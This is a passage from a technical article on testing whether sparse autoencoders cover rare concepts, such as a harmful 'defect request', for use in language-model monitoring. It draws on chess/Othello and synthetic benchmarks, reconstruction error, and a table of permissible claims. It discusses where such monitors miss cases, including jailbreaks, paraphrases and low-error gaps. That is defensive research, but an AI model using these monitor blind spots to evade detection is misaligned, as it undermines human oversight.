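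Sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents were active. Widening an SAE to capture a rare concept may therefore produce a latent that misses more examples of that concept.

The published test left out rare latents because it needed 15 examples from 2 million tokens. Finding 15 examples of the defect request would take about 750 million tokens. The test also used excerpts with 10 tokens on either side of the active one, which would cut off most of the request before the control token. The team should instead supply its own full prompts and ask for versions with a different industry, defect and wording. It should request these versions after choosing the latent, so that they can't influence the choice.

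If the latent is active on all 30 fresh paraphrases, the same sample-size rule lets the team be about 95% confident that the latent will be active on at least 90% of similar requests. The test doesn't cover jailbreaks or requests in other languages, which need their own paraphrases.

For a request this rare, a latent that is also active on 0.1% of ordinary prompts will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

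### Retraining and probing

Latents vary between random seeds, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* suggests that using more seeds won't eliminate this variation. The share of latents found in only one run seemed to level off above zero as the number of runs grew.

Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction scores level off too early, so the team should judge the new run by the latent's direction and its activity on the test prompts. If the latent appears in only one of five runs, the team can still use that SAE, but it can't claim that its training recipe covers the request.

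Retraining can also show why a latent is missing. Doubling the dictionary width only halves the threshold, which is far too little to close a 1,500-fold shortfall. Adding about 12,200 examples would test whether the latent is missing because the training data has too few of them. A control run should add the same number of matched harmless prompts, since the new format alone might change the dictionary.

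Sparsity is another possible cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features with 20 active latents per input, but 23.4% with 50. If L0 drifts when a team changes the text, the team won't know which change produced the latent.

The probe on raw activations shows whether there was anything for the SAE to find at this layer, as in the earlier diagnosis of failed detectors. It should use the same labels and token positions as the search for latents.

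### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a model represents when it processes ordinary text. For board games, the list can be closer to complete, because a program can work out the position after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small models trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers.

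Their coverage score looks for the best single latent for each property in a set $G$, such as "there is a knight on f3":

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{j,\,t}\,F_1(j,t;g)$$

Here $F_1(j,t;g)$ is the F1 score of latent $j$ as a detector of property $g$, counting the latent as active when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. A second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents per property. It uses 1,000 games to find the latents that are at least 95% precise for a given piece on a given square. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that piece on that square whenever any of those latents is active, then checks the predictions.

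| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes recovered the location of nearly every piece from the models' activations, but the best SAEs reached only about half the maximum coverage. Board reconstruction was much better because many latents responded to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Together, these latents can reveal the board position even when no latent corresponds to a single piece on a single square.

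The chess study also shows why the controls matter. The next table compares scores for some strategic properties.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
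| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 reached by an SAE for an untrained model. The number of moves played is probably enough to guess that a queen is still on the board. For forks and pins, low coverage doesn't prove that the SAE is at fault, because the probes also did poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about interpreting low coverage scores.

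Surface clues can produce a good score in other ways. An SAE on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on board reconstruction when Karvonen and colleagues ignored pieces on their starting squares. Including those pieces raised its score to 0.52, because most pieces haven't moved early in a game. In the defect example, prompt length or a stock opening phrase could also raise the score.

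SAEs with 8,192 latents also had better coverage than those with 4,096, although the two sizes didn't differ on the usual measures of sparsity and prediction loss. This result supports testing for latents directly, but the researchers chose the properties themselves and didn't vary how often each one occurred.

Synthetic data lets researchers set how often each feature occurs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in artificial activations, with frequencies from 40% to 0.05%. Some features occurred together, and some occurred only when a broader one did. The best SAEs, which had 4,096 latents, detected their best-matching features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAE type with the best reconstruction was poor at recovering the planted features.

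The benchmark also shows the limits of the $1/N$ rule. With 4,096 latents, the rule's threshold is about one in 4,100, and every planted feature is common enough to pass. But there are 16,384 features, so most of them can't have their own latent. The planted frequencies fall more slowly than under Zipf's law, and the rule was already in doubt for distributions like that.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports recovery separately for five groups of planted features, from the most to the least frequent. This is more useful than a single average, which could hide that an SAE recovered all the common features and none of the rare ones. The paper counts a feature as covered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Training changes that revived inactive latents improved recovery even among the rarest features, and the paper's own method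 did better still in every group.

Metrics also need testing, and synthetic data makes this possible. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes SAEs with random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions, and an artificial one that outputs the true features perfectly. A coverage score is useful only if it can separate the perfect SAE from the random ones.

All of these planted features are far more common than one token in 50 million. Even in the most skewed synthetic data in *Position*, the rarest of ten groups of features appears in about 0.6% of examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real models may contain structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

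A team could plant the defect request in real training text to measure a threshold closer to its own case, rather than rely on the borrowed one. It would train otherwise identical SAEs with 8, 80, 800 and 12,200 examples and record the smallest number at which a sensitive latent appears. This would require several training runs.

### Contexts that nobody has named

All six tests require somebody to think of the context first. Searching for tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly could in principle find contexts nobody thought of, since a missing latent should cause a reconstruction error.

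*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in open SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In most layers, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, though it explained less in the first and last few. Larger SAEs also tended to struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a list of high-error tokens will consist largely of text that is hard for SAEs in general.

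They then split the error into the part that a linear function of the activation could predict and the rest. Missing features should mostly fall in the predictable part, because each is a direction in the activation. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at the same L0. A new SAE trained on that part had a higher FVU than one trained on the predictable part (0.59 against 0.54), and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. So some of the error probably doesn't come from missing features, and a large error is weak evidence of a missing concept.

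A manual search is also unlikely to work. If the team flags the worst 0.1% of its 400 million tokens, it has 400,000 to check. Even if all 8 defect requests are among them, only one flagged token in 50,000 is relevant. Grouping the flagged tokens by subject would help, though eight examples could easily be put in a larger group about factories or inspections and missed.

The search can fail completely if the SAE reconstructs the request well from latents for inspections, defects and secrecy. Position is also a problem, because Engels and colleagues studied only tokens after the first 200 in each text, and short harmful requests usually fall within those first 200.

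The reconstruction error is still worth keeping. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), which looks for defects in images, trained an SAE only on calibration data and kept its reconstruction error because unfamiliar anomalies could leave information there that the latents missed. A language-model monitor could likewise pass the error to a separate detector. People can then use high error to find text worth reading, but they can't take low error as proof that nothing is missing.

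### Which claims the results permit

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a latent's label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as better supported if it also survives difficult counterexamples. The same caution applies to coverage in the table.

| Pattern of results | Claim it permits | Claim it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|
| The context is very rare in the training data, with no other tests | The SAE is at risk of lacking a dedicated latent | The SAE has no useful latents for the context |
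| Total FVU is low, with no separate result for the slice | The SAE reconstructs common text well | The SAE covers the context |
| Slice FVU is normal and a raw probe works, but no single latent does | The model has the information, and the search found no dedicated latent | The SAE has lost the information |
| A raw probe works, but the same probe on reconstructions fails | The SAE loses information needed for detection | More examples alone would fix the problem |
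| A latent catches fresh paraphrases and ignores matched harmless prompts | The SAE has latent coverage for the kinds of prompt tested | The latent will catch new jailbreaks |
| A latent has a clear meaning but misses many paraphrases | An active latent is a useful clue | An inactive latent shows that the context is absent |
| A latent appears in one run but not in others | That particular SAE has the latent | The training recipe reliably produces it |
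| A latent appears across seeds after adding examples, but not in the control runs | The extra examples helped produce the latent | The same number would be enough for other contexts |
| A raw probe and all latents fail | The tests found no usable signal at this layer | The SAE's training data caused the failure |
| A search of high-error tokens finds nothing | The reviewed tokens revealed no obvious gap | The dictionary covers contexts that nobody has named |
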